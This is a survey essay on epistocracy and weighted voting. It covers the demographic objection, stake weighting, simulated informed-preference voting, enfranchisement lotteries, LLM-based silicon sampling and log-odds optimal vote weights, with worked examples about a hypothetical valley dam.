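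Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments have to take account of the interests of everyone who can vote, because otherwise they risk losing power. Brennan's point that a single vote protects nobody doesn't answer this argument, because the demographic objection concerns whole groups. A group without votes might still do well if voters were generous enough, but it would depend on that generosity lasting.

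### Mulligan's viability constraint

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan answers Estlund with what he calls the viability constraint, the principle that an objection to one form of government is sound only if it doesn't rule out every plausible form. He argues that people could reasonably suspect democratic electorates of hidden biases too.

Mulligan accepts that many modestly competent judges can do better than one excellent judge, but he points out that voters may share biases that cancel this advantage. He cites Caplan's claims that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, confuses saving labour with destroying wealth, and is too gloomy about the economy. He also cites studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. If suspicion of hidden biases is enough to reject epistocracy,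 he says, this evidence should be enough to reject democracy too.

Mulligan also thinks that Estlund accepts objections on far too little evidence. No amount of research could answer the suspicion that educated people have some damaging trait that nobody can name. As a parody, he argues that because American democracy has wrongly denied the vote to black people, women, Native Americans and young adults, it may at every moment be wrongly excluding some group that people will recognise only later. He calls this a bad argument against democracy, but says Estlund is committed to accepting it.

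Mulligan's argument seriously weakens Estlund's version of the demographic objection. Estlund's defence is that unequal votes place some people permanently under others, and so need a justification that equal votes don't. Mulligan replies that people in a democracy are already subject to police, officials and regulators whom they can't vote out. But citizens can vote for the politicians who appoint those officials and write the rules they follow. Unequal votes would give some citizens less say over those politicians too, so Mulligan's reply doesn't show that equal and unequal votes need the same justification.

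The constraint doesn't affect Ingham and Wiens's argument, as they point out. They claim that epistocrats want to change the constitution to improve decisions, but haven't given a good reason to expect that the change would do so. They don't claim to show that epistocracy is illegitimate or that democracy makes better decisions. Someone equally unsure about both systems might still keep the one she had, or choose between them on grounds of fairness.

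### The objection turned on democratic reform

Gibbons accepts this reasoning but thinks it has awkward consequences. If someone in an existing epistocracy proposed giving everyone the vote, epistocracy's defenders could reply that the new voters might have traits that would make decisions worse. Reformers would then have no reason to expect better judgement from a larger electorate. The objection therefore favours whichever system a country already has.

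The demographic objection applies to some real reforms. Mill argued that denying women equal rights was unjust and that it held back human improvement. His opponents said that women had traits that made them unfit to vote, and Gibbons points out that such claims are hard to refute decisively in advance. The objection therefore weakens the argument that women's votes would lead to better decisions, but not the argument from injustice. Proposals to lower the voting age, or to give young people more power because they would decide better about the distant future, face the same difficulty. Young people may care more about the distant future, but they may also be less mature.

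Gibbons adds that democracies already contain institutions run by experts. Economic research suggests that central banks with more independence from politicians produce lower inflation and steadier growth. He thinks doubts about hidden traits should make people cautious about democratising such banks. He also argues that the good general record of democracies doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show what would happen if a particular group gained power over a particular kind of decision.

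His argument succeeds against people who defend wider suffrage purely because it makes electorates wiser. But there were always other arguments for giving women the vote, including one from stakes. Laws on marriage, property and work affected women enormously, and politicians who didn't need their votes could ignore them. That argument works even if women judge no better than men. The record of central banks is evidence about experts with a narrow task, where Ingham and Wiens already allow that expertise can be trusted. It is weak evidence about whether to restrict who can vote for a parliament.

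Gibbons also allows that people may learn whether a reform works by trying it. This would help Brennan's case for trying an exam on a small scale first, but only if people could agree on how to recognise better decisions.

### What weighting by stakes would restore

Moraro (2018) objects in *Against Epistocracy* that Brennan overlooks that bad voting affects some citizens more than others. Poorer people often depend more on public schools, clinics and benefits. If they also fail the exam more often, it takes power away from many of the people most at risk from the bad decisions it is meant to prevent.

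Suppose the valley has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are tenants living below the dam site. If 50 tenants and 550 other people pass an exam required to vote, the tenants' share of the vote falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Now suppose each tenant has eight times as much at stake in the dam as each of the other adults. If the valley drops the exam and weights votes by stakes, the tenants have 1,600 votes out of 2,400, or about 67 per cent.

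If the valley keeps the exam and weights the votes of those who pass by stake, the tenants get only 42 per cent of the vote, because the 150 who failed have no votes to weight. The 50 who passed may also be the tenants with the best chance of finding a job in the city, and so the least worried about losing their homes. Stake weights can therefore repair only some of the damage that an exam does.

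Weighting by stakes also doesn't guarantee that each group gets its share of influence. Tenants might each have half as much at stake as anyone else in high street parking, which would give them 11 per cent of the votes on it. A group with small stakes in most of the questions put to a vote would usually have less than its share. A group's total influence also depends on who decides which questions the valley votes on and how officials measure stakes.

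A believer in the proportionality principle therefore can't accept the unfairness version as it stands, because on that version it would also be unfair to give the tenants 67 per cent of the votes when they are 20 per cent of the population. She could say instead that a group is under-represented when it has less weight than its stakes warrant. By this standard, the exam is very unfair to the tenants on the dam but hardly unfair to them on parking.

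Stakes, like knowledge, can go along with other traits. In the flood example, people who have lived through a flood probably also have more to lose from the next one. If their votes counted double, the average vote would be right 55.7 per cent of the time, up from 52.7 per cent. But the example is a lucky case, and elsewhere the people with the most at stake might be the worst judges. For instance, a village that depends on a shrinking fish stock might be the last to believe that the stock is shrinking.

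The demographic objection matters less to the case for stake weights when interests conflict, because stake weighting then requires people to know what is good for themselves, not what is good for everyone. When people share an interest, we can't assume that those with the most to lose will judge best, just as we can't assume it of those who pass an exam.

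## Simulating what an informed public would choose

A voting exam excludes people, and those who pass may differ from everyone else in ways that make them worse judges. Brennan suggests letting everyone vote and then estimating statistically what the same public would prefer if it were well informed. The government would act on that estimate. Brennan called this a "simulated oracle" in the Los Angeles Times (2016) and later named it enlightened preference voting.

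The method comes from research on opinion surveys. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus applied it to American surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that people's low and uneven knowledge can seriously distort measures of public opinion. In *The case for modelled democracy*, the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposes using it to decide elections.

### How the estimate works

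Suppose the valley is voting on the dam. Every adult votes, takes a short quiz and gives details such as her age, income, occupation and address. A statistician then uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes or no answer, to work out how votes vary with quiz scores among people who are otherwise alike. In its simplest form, the model is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + bKᵢ + c₁Dᵢ₁ + c₂Dᵢ₂ + …

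Here pᵢ is the probability that person *i* votes for the dam, Kᵢ is her quiz score, and each D is one of her other characteristics. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a vote for the dam. The statistician finds the values of a, b and the c's that best fit the votes people cast. She then replaces everyone's quiz score with full marks, leaves their other characteristics alone, and calculates a new probability p*ᵢ for each person. The enlightened result is the average of these probabilities:

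P* = (p*₁ + p*₂ + … + p*ₙ) / n

Suppose the quiz has four questions and b is 0.3. Given her other characteristics, a farmer who gets one question right has a 40 per cent chance of voting for the dam, or a log-odds of about −0.41. Full marks would raise her log-odds by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to 0.49, or a 62 per cent chance. She therefore counts as 0.62 of a vote for the dam and 0.38 of a vote against it.

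This method weights each kind of person by their share of the population, unlike counting only the best-informed people's votes. The simplest model assumes that knowledge moves everyone in the same direction, but learning the facts about the dam might turn farmers against it and townspeople in favour. A more flexible model would include a separate effect of knowledge for each kind of person. Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't list any such effects in his own models.

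### When the form leaves something out

In the example of the 4,000 voters choosing between two flood defences, 55.8 per cent of a fully informed public would pick the safer one, compared with 52.7 per cent of the actual voters. The simulation gets the informed figure right if the form asks people whether they have lived through a flood. If it doesn't, the statistician can only give everyone the average vote of those who know hydrology. Few of those people have been in a flood, and only 48.9 per cent of them pick the safer defence, so the simulated public would reject it although the real public would have chosen it.

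Ahlstrom-Vij considers a similar worry, that the quiz measures textbook knowledge and misses what people know from experiences such as hunger or racism. He replies that this knowledge correlates with characteristics the model includes, such as income and race, so the simulation preserves it.

How well a stand-in for flood experience works depends on how closely the two go together. Suppose the form asks only whether people live on low ground, and that 80 per cent of those who have lived through a flood do, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The simulation would put support for the safer defence at 51.1 per cent, which is better than leaving out floods but worse than counting the votes. Because the estimate rests on the answers of only 1,000 informed people, it would also pick the wrong defence about a quarter of the time. A stand-in that classifies four in five people correctly is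 therefore not good enough here.

### How far actual and informed preferences differ

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that, across the questions in Althaus's later book, support for a policy differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points between the actual public and the simulated one. Individuals' probabilities of supporting a policy changed by an average of 12.8 points, but many of these changes cancelled out. The simulated public favoured a different side from the actual public on nearly half the questions about how government should operate. It was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and the limits of government.

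Others have simulated elections. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, summarises studies by Larry Bartels, André Blais and colleagues, Henrik Oscarsson, and Yosef Bhatti.

| Researchers | Elections | Average effect of full knowledge | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartels | Six US presidential | Democrats lose almost 2 points and incumbents almost 5 | No winner |
| Blais and colleagues | Six Canadian | 2.3 points | Probably one result |
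| Oscarsson | Six Swedish | Right-wing parties gain 2.7 points | Probably two results |
| Bhatti | Three for the European Parliament | 3.5 points | Support for two parties, by over 10 points each |

Ahlstrom-Vij tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people. Remain's support rose from 49.4 per cent to 54.5 per cent when he simulated everyone getting full marks. It rose to 55.7 per cent when he left out party identity and union membership, but only to 51.9 per cent when he included a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Remain won 48.1 per cent of the real vote, so any of these shifts could have changed the result.

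All three models favoured Remain, which is somewhat reassuring. But the effect of knowledge was more than twice as large in one model as in another, so the choice of model could decide the winner in other close votes. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, but somebody would still have to decide which models are reasonable.

His later study used a survey of 30,842 people and found an effect of 4.3 points, which rose to 6.5 points when he removed 431 people whose answers fitted the model badly. Removing unusual answers is ordinary practice in statistics, but in an election it would mean discarding those people's votes. In the earlier study, he dropped about 18 per cent of those who had said how they voted because their answers to other questions were missing. An election authority would need some way to count the votes of people who refused to give their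 income.

### Is modelled democracy an epistocracy?

Ahlstrom-Vij calls his proposal modelled democracy. He thinks it deals with public ignorance without taking the vote from anyone, and that it meets Estlund's requirement that a political arrangement be one no reasonable person could object to. Parties would have to appeal to what people would want if they knew more, so he expects its effects to grow as they change their policies.

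Citizens would take part through a long interview about their views, like those in academic election surveys. Ahlstrom-Vij cites research suggesting that people accept decisions they disagree with if they feel heard, and he expects the interviews to have this effect. That may be too hopeful, because someone who found that the model had turned her vote against the dam into a probable vote for it might feel less heard than if nobody had interviewed her.

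Brennan classifies the simulated oracle as an epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij says this is a mistake, since everyone takes part and the model is meant to follow the preferences of the whole public. One way to settle the dispute is to ask how much each person's vote affects the result.

Suppose equal numbers of people get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 questions right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the statistician fits a straight line to the votes instead of a logistic curve, and ignores everything but quiz scores. The simulated result is then exactly the same as if she had counted the votes with these weights:

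| Questions right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each vote | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Someone with full marks has three votes, and someone who gets nothing right has a vote that counts against whatever she votes for. If more of the worst-informed people vote for the dam, the line slopes downward as knowledge rises, so the model predicts less support at full marks. Mulligan's scheme can also produce negative votes, but it identifies who is usually wrong by comparing people's past votes, whereas here a negative vote results from a low quiz score.

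If the model also includes a category such as tenant or landowner, a person's weight depends on how much she knows compared with others in the same category. The weights within each category add up to its share of the population. Tenants as a group therefore keep their power, but some of it shifts from those who know least to those who know most.

As Brennan says, the system gives more power to individuals who know more. But it treats groups equally, as Ahlstrom-Vij says, so this version of epistocracy largely escapes the demographic objection. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's terms, the better-informed tenants act as trustees for the others. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think adults should represent themselves, and the other tenants haven't chosen these trustees.

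### Who writes the quiz

To stop a governing party from rigging the quiz, Brennan suggests using an existing test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting voters choose the test. He thinks people who can't judge trade policy may still be able to say what a good voter should know.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the choice of questions matters less than people expect, because those who know a lot about one part of politics usually know a lot about others. A good question, like a medical test, detects a sign that usually goes with political knowledge. Short quizzes also give much the same results as long ones. In his referendum study, two of the six questions were too easy to be useful, so "fully informed" meant answering the other four correctly.

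This is a good defence of quizzes in surveys, where nobody has a reason to prepare. In an election, a party could teach its supporters the four answers. Their scores would then no longer be a sign of wider knowledge, but the model would still treat them as the valley's best judges.

People could also lie about their backgrounds. In the flood example, each informed person who has lived through a flood represents eight people, while each one who hasn't represents about two. An engineer who had never seen a flood could more than triple his influence by saying he had. Ordinary elections give people no such reason to lie, because a person's vote counts the same whatever her background.

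### Does knowledge change people's votes?

Well-informed people may vote differently because of what they know, or because they were different kinds of people to begin with. In a later study, Ahlstrom-Vij tries to separate the two explanations by giving extra weight to informed people whose backgrounds make it unlikely that they would be informed. This makes the informed and uninformed groups look alike in income, education and the other recorded characteristics. A randomised experiment would also balance unrecorded characteristics, but this method can't, so the selection problem that Ingham and Wiens describe remains.

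In the referendum study, controlling for authoritarian attitudes cut the effect of knowledge from 5.1 points to 2.5. If those attitudes are a fixed part of personality, the smaller number is probably nearer the truth. But Ahlstrom-Vij argues that learning about politics early in life can stop such attitudes from developing. If so, controlling for them hides part of the effect of knowledge. One survey taken at one time can't show which is right.

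Some of the results are also puzzling. Althaus found that a fully informed public would want fewer government services but more taxation, a finding the political scientist Robert Erikson discusses in a passage Caplan quotes in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* (Bet On It). People may want this because they understand government debt, or the result may come from adding together the views of different kinds of well-informed people.

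Ahlstrom-Vij answers the worry about hidden bias much as Mulligan does. If a critic names a missing characteristic, statisticians should add it to the model. A critic who merely suspects that one is missing is asking for a certainty that no electoral system can offer. This is a reasonable reply to Estlund, who thinks a vague doubt is enough, but it is less effective against Ingham and Wiens, who ask for a positive reason to expect better decisions.

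Adding characteristics also requires more data. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten people for each number it estimates. The referendum model estimated 67, so it needed at least 670 people and used 1,467. Ahlstrom-Vij would not use a model like this where fewer than 1,000 people can vote, so a village might well be too small.

Even a large electorate may contain few well-informed people from some groups. Althaus found that full knowledge would change individual views most among people who were poor, lived in the countryside or had left school early. These groups also have fewer well-informed members, so the method has the least evidence for its largest corrections to people's votes.

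### Whose preference is it?

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people's real preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. He imagines someone who chooses a policy that reduces immigration because she thinks it will help the economy, and later learns that immigration tends to help it. She would regret her choice in a way she would not regret a stranger's. He thinks this is because she acted against what she had wanted all along.

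The example makes it plausible that people sometimes vote against their own aims. But this woman learned the facts and changed her mind herself, whereas the model predicts what people with her characteristics would probably do. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* discusses a related theory, that people's welfare consists in getting what they would want if they were informed. Critics of this theory question whether informed preferences exist, whether anyone can reconstruct them and whether they matter morally. The problem of reconstructing them is severe for the model, because two tenants with identical answers on the form get the same predicted vote, even if one voted for the dam and the other against it. Even someone who got every question right has her vote replaced by the average for people like her.

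The method works better for the public as a whole than for individuals, because errors about individuals can cancel out if they aren't all in the same direction. An estimate of 57 per cent support might be accurate even if it is wrong about many of the valley's residents. It would then be useful evidence about informed opinion, but Ahlstrom-Vij's claim that the people still rule themselves requires the predicted votes to be their own.

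A person can also use the model without giving up her vote. In Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), Ahlstrom-Vij offered British voters a website that predicted how an informed person like them would vote, and advised them to consider the prediction. This fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's preference for knowledge to influence decisions through persuasion, because voters can ignore the prediction. A reader commented that whoever designed the model could still choose categories that produced the result they wanted, much as politicians redraw electoral districts.

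If people relied on the predictions instead of learning about politics, the model would eventually have few informed voters to learn from. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people already have little reason to inform themselves, and that wanting to act on their real preferences would give them a reason. But a website that predicts those preferences for them removes much of that reason.

### The enfranchisement lottery

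López-Guerra, in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, would inform real people instead of estimating what they would think if informed. Only people chosen by lottery would vote, after studying the options together.

The lottery solves the problem of the missing question, because a random sample includes about the right share of people who have lived through a flood, even if no one thought to ask about floods. Its drawback is sampling error. If 51 per cent of an informed public would support the dam, a random sample of 1,000 voters would reject it about a quarter of the time. With the 10,000 voters Brennan mentions, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time.

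Brennan doubts that a few days of study can teach people enough social science. Ahlstrom-Vij agrees that people need habits of thought that take longer to acquire. López-Guerra answers that voters need to know what a policy is likely to do, but not why. A parent can decide well about a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists, without becoming one. López-Guerra suggests having fifty randomly chosen economics professors score the candidates' economic proposals for voters to read. A voter can learn from one sentence that only 2 per cent of a panel of economists agreed in 2017 that a proposed American tax reform would promote growth.

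The professors would have influence, but the voters could disregard their scores. The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that an organiser could still bias the study sessions. López-Guerra accepts this but points out that someone could bias a quiz just as easily. This seems right, though a hundred people with a biased organiser might notice and complain, whereas few citizens could spot a biased regression.

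The main loss from choosing voters by lottery is that most people don't vote in any given election. López-Guerra compares the winners to people whom a lottery makes billionaires for a day. They would hardly become a superior class, because they would return to ordinary life the next day and anyone might be chosen next. The comparison is imperfect because voters' choices have lasting effects on everyone else. He replies that the losers can tell the winners that they could just as easily have been chosen themselves. This answers Kolodny's worry about social rank better than any similar defence of a model could, since people who do badly on one quiz will often do badly on the next. But a tenant whose home the dam would flood might still find it hard to accept that she had no vote on it this year.

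### Language models as simulated publics

Both the regression and the lottery need real people to answer questions. Some companies now ask AI language models to answer as a person of a certain age, race and income would, which pollsters call silicon sampling. In principle, this could simulate the informed tenants whom a survey can't find. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to research by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model given people's demographic details reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. Later studies found that such models misrepresent subgroups and that their answers depend on the order and labelling of the options.

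Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one AI system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by up to 12.8 points, about twice the average gap that Althaus found between actual and informed opinion. Newer models and more data didn't help. The system may have done well on the first two questions because so many polls on them have been published. A vote on a new dam is more like the newer or less prominent questions, where the system did worse.

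Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 with added information about people's turnout and attitudes. This information sometimes made the estimates worse, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was wrong by 11.3 points. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared a model's answers with those of 2,000 American adults on questions that pollsters and market researchers submitted in December 2025. The model did not reproduce people's answers on either political or non-political subjects.

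Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. But the Pew Research Center, which also surveys people, reports that many other studies have found similar faults. AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree. Averaging doesn't cancel out errors like these. According to *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), Pew published a report titled *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really* on 30 September 2026.

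The errors seem to be largest for small groups, where a substitute for real people would be most useful. Briefly's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* summarises a test in which the error averaged about 8 points across demographic groups but reached 15 for black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which develops a method for simulating survey answers, also cautions against replacing surveys with simulated samples, especially for groups that are scarce in the models' training data.

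Pew expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately. Even if it does, these tests measure only how well a model predicts what people actually say. Checking a model's account of what fully informed tenants would say requires asking tenants who have become informed.

### Adding stakes

The simulated oracle corrects for differences in knowledge but counts everyone equally. A believer in the proportionality principle could change this at the last step by weighting each person's predicted vote by her stake, sᵢ:

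P* = (s₁p*₁ + s₂p*₂ + … + sₙp*ₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The regression estimates what each kind of person would choose if informed, and the weights separately determine how much that choice counts.

In the valley example, each of the 200 tenants has eight times as much at stake in the dam as each of the other 800 adults. At present, 60 per cent of the tenants and 55 per cent of the others support the dam. If everyone understood the plans, support would fall to 25 per cent among the tenants because they would know about the flood risk, and rise to 65 per cent among the others because they would know how much they would save on electricity. The table shows the dam's share of the vote.

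| | Everyone counts equally | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 56% | 58% |
| Predicted votes at full knowledge | 57% | 38% |

Stopping the dam takes both stake weights and better information, because most of the tenants misjudge their own interests when uninformed and the other 800 can outvote them when votes count equally. The simplest regression would not show this, because it assumes that knowledge moves both groups in the same direction.

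Stake weights also magnify any error in estimating the informed views of the people with the most at stake. If the estimate of informed tenants' support is wrong by 6 points, the result is wrong by about 1 point when everyone counts equally, but by 4 points with stake weights. An error that large is a serious risk if only a few dozen tenants did well on the quiz. The tenants could reduce this risk by learning about the dam and voting for themselves, which is what Brighouse and Fleurbaey would want anyway. In an ordinary stake-weighted vote, each tenant would cast her own eight votes, whereas here the statistician's model estimates how she would cast them if she were informed.

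## The best weights when everyone wants the same answer

When the valley's residents all want the dam if and only if it is safe, the best weight for each person's vote is the log-odds of her competence, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is her probability of being right. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, report that Shapley had proved it independently.

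### Why the weights are log-odds

The result relies on these assumptions:

- One of two options is correct, and everyone wants the correct one.
- Before anyone votes, the two options are equally likely to be correct.
- Whoever sets the weights knows each person's competence, which is the same whichever option is correct.
- People judge independently, so learning that one person is right tells you nothing about whether another is.
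- Both kinds of mistake are equally bad.
- Everyone votes for the option she believes is correct.

Suppose an engineer who is right 90 per cent of the time says the dam is safe, and a farmer who is right 60 per cent of the time says it isn't. If the dam is safe, the chance of getting these two votes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The votes are six times as likely if the dam is safe, so the valley's residents should go with the engineer.

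The same comparison works for any number of voters. If A is correct, the chance of a particular pattern of votes is pᵢ for each person who voted for A, multiplied by 1 − pᵢ for each person who voted for B. If B is correct, the two swap places. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

(product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's voters) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's voters)

A is more likely to be correct if this is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should choose A if

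sum of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over A's voters > sum of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over B's voters

This is a majority vote weighted by log-odds. No other rule can do better, because every rule must give A or B for each pattern of votes, and this one always gives the more likely answer. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) contains a short proof along these lines.

| Chance of being right | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
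|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Someone who does only as well as a coin flip gets no weight, and someone who does worse gets a negative one. A person's weight depends only on her own competence, which Shapley and Grofman find surprising. But her power still depends on who else is voting, so the same weight can make her a dictator in one group and leave her with no influence in another.

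Stakes do not appear in the formula. If the dam's failure would ruin the farmer but harm the engineer only slightly, the engineer should still have more than five times the farmer's weight, because the farmer's potential loss is not evidence of whether the dam is safe.

Stakes do affect how sure the valley should be before it builds. Suppose building an unsafe dam would be nine times as bad for the valley as rejecting a safe one. The valley should then build only if the dam is more than nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe. This means its supporters' total weight must exceed its opponents' by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, which is the weight of one person who is right 90 per cent of the time. The farmers' potential losses are part of the reason for this higher threshold, but they don't give the farmers' judgements more weight. Shapley and Grofman similarly say that if one option is more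 likely or more desirable at the outset, the group should change the size of the majority it requires and leave the individual weights alone.

The first assumption excludes cases where people want different things. Shapley and Grofman accept this limit but add that many apparent disagreements about goals are really disagreements about what a policy will do.

### A group of five

Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent of the time. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority with log-odds weights is right 92.7 per cent of the time.

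The three weaker members have a combined weight of 1.2, less than the 2.2 of either stronger member, so the two stronger members win whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the other three decide by majority. The table shows the group's chance of being right in each case.

| The two stronger members | How often | One of them decides alone | Simple majority | Log-odds weights |
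|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 100% | 93.6% | 100% |
| One right | 18% | 50% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

Simple majority does worse mainly because the three weaker members sometimes outvote the two stronger ones when both are right. Following one of the stronger members avoids this, but when the two disagree, that member is right only half the time. Letting the three weaker members break the tie works better, because each is right 60 per cent of the time.

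The weights don't have to be exact. Giving the stronger members three votes each and the others one each always produces the same result as the exact weights, because the same combinations of people win. But a small change in competence can change the best rule. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. The best rule is to let the third decide alone, since her weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two's combined 0.61. If the first person improves to 65 per cent, the first two together outweigh the third, and the best rule becomes a simple majority.

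Berend and Kontorovich show that the best rule's chance of error is small if and only if the sum of (pᵢ − ½) ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over all members is large. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time adds 0.88 to this sum, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time adds 0.04. A group can therefore become reliable by adding a few excellent judges or a great many mediocre ones.

### When the best rule is close to one person, one vote

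In large groups, the formula often doesn't favour rule by a few experts. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) simulated groups whose members each had at least a 50% chance of being right. They drew the members' competences from a bell curve cut off at both ends, and tried nine averages and nine spreads for each group size.

The best weights were almost always equal or close to equal, and they almost always led to the same choice as a simple majority. When competence varied little, a simple majority was the best rule. In large groups with a wide spread of competence, exactly equal weights were almost never the best, but the chance that the best rule would leave most members with no influence shrank towards zero.

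The results were weaker when Baharad and colleagues drew competences from a beta distribution, which can put most people at the two extremes. The expected chance that the best weights were equal or nearly equal was then at least 61 per cent in groups of three to eleven people, and 92 per cent in groups of 21 or more. The best rule agreed with the majority at least 93 per cent of the time in the smaller groups and 95 per cent in the larger ones.

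When the two rules differ, the weighted one is more likely to be right, so a difference of 5 per cent could matter a great deal if the question is whether a dam will hold.

The finding fails when the spread is wide and the average is either high or low. Nearly everyone is then either an excellent judge or little better than chance, and the best rule concentrates power in the excellent judges even in large groups. Suppose 101 people vote on the dam, of whom five are right 95 per cent of the time and the other 96 are guessing. A simple majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, because the guesses often outweigh the votes of the five. If only the five vote, their majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

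Baharad and colleagues think a bell curve describes society better than these extremes do. This is plausible for general political judgement, where most people know a little, but less so for a technical question such as whether a particular foundation will crack, which a few people can answer and the rest can only guess at. The simulations therefore support equal votes more strongly for elections than for engineering questions.

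They also exclude the possibility that worries Brennan most, that many voters do worse than chance. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that for some spreads of competence, a large majority will almost surely choose the wrong option. It also considers weights that can't fall below one, so that nobody formally loses a vote, but then someone who is usually wrong still pulls the group in the wrong direction.

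### Learning competence from past answers

The formula assumes that somebody knows how competent everyone is. If a person got k out of m past questions right, the obvious estimate of her competence is k/m, and one could calculate her weight from that.

Estimating competence from only a few questions can go badly wrong. A person whose true competence is 60 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of getting three questions out of three right. Her estimated competence would then be 100 per cent and her weight infinite, so she alone would decide the outcome. If someone else also had a perfect record and disagreed with her, the rule would give no answer.

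Berend and Kontorovich consider two remedies. One is to give someone with k right answers out of m the much flatter weight k/m − ½, which is never infinite. They conjecture that even if everyone's true competence were known, using these weights instead of log-odds would never lower a group's accuracy by more than a sixteenth, or about six percentage points. The other remedy is to start with an assumption about how competence varies and update it with each answer. If every level of competence is equally likely at first, the weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). Someone with three right answers out of three then gets a weight of ln 4, the same as someone known to be right 80 per cent of the time.

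They tested these weights on simulated groups of five. When they chose the members' competences to make the flat weights look as bad as possible, the simple estimate became the best of the three methods after about 13 past questions. When they drew competences at random, the simple estimate needed about 60 questions on average to overtake the flat weights, and the updating method did best throughout. Someone who votes in a national election every four years would need about fifty years to answer 13 questions and more than two centuries to answer 60.

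### Learning competence without knowing the right answers

In elections, there is also no way to look up the right answer afterwards, but one could instead judge people by how often they agree with others. Shapley and Grofman cite work showing that, under reasonable assumptions, how often a person agrees with the majority is a good guide to her log-odds of being right. They report that Miller used this method to combine test-takers' answers to multiple-choice exams, and that the combined answers scored well above the average test-taker's.

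Measuring competence by agreement with an imperfect judge makes people look more alike than they are. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, imagine a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time and estimates an expert's competence by how often the two of them would agree. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, they are both right or both wrong 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of the time, so she would rate this excellent expert barely better than a coin toss.

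This may matter less than it seems, because everyone else's estimate shrinks too. In their example, the experts are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and the best rule is to follow the last one. The group is right 89.8 per cent of the time with the judge's weights and 82 per cent with equal votes. The judge would need a competence above 96.2 per cent, higher than any expert's, to arrive at the best rule herself.

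Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that averaging the weights proposed by several judges gives the best weights if the judges' errors about each expert's odds cancel out. But judges who rate experts by how often the experts agree with them tend to make the same error, which averaging can't remove. Unless a judge is perfect or always wrong, her estimate is closer to one half than the truth is.

Mulligan wants to weight citizens' votes using a method called Q, which also infers competence from agreement. It starts by giving every voter a provisional competence, such as 60 per cent. It uses these figures and the voting records to calculate how likely each option in each past election was to be correct. It then re-estimates each voter's competence from how likely her choices were to be correct, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. Agreeing with voters who seem competent therefore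 counts for more than agreeing with those who don't, and siding with a near-unanimous vote counts for more than siding with a narrow majority.

Mulligan simulated seven voters in eleven elections. A simple majority picked the right option in six of them, and Q's weights picked it in all eleven. Q's perfect score is limited evidence for the method, because Q was deciding the same elections it had learned from. The best voter, whose competence was 90 per cent, was also lucky to be right every time, which would happen in only about 31 per cent of such simulations. Q estimated her competence at 99 per cent and gave her about twice the weight she deserved.

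Q can't tell from the records alone whether the voters are good or bad judges, because the same votes would be just as likely if each voter's chances of being right and wrong were swapped and every correct answer were reversed. Q therefore has to assume that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Mulligan thinks this is a modest assumption, since politics would be hopeless without it. But if it were false, the method would give the best judges negative weights.

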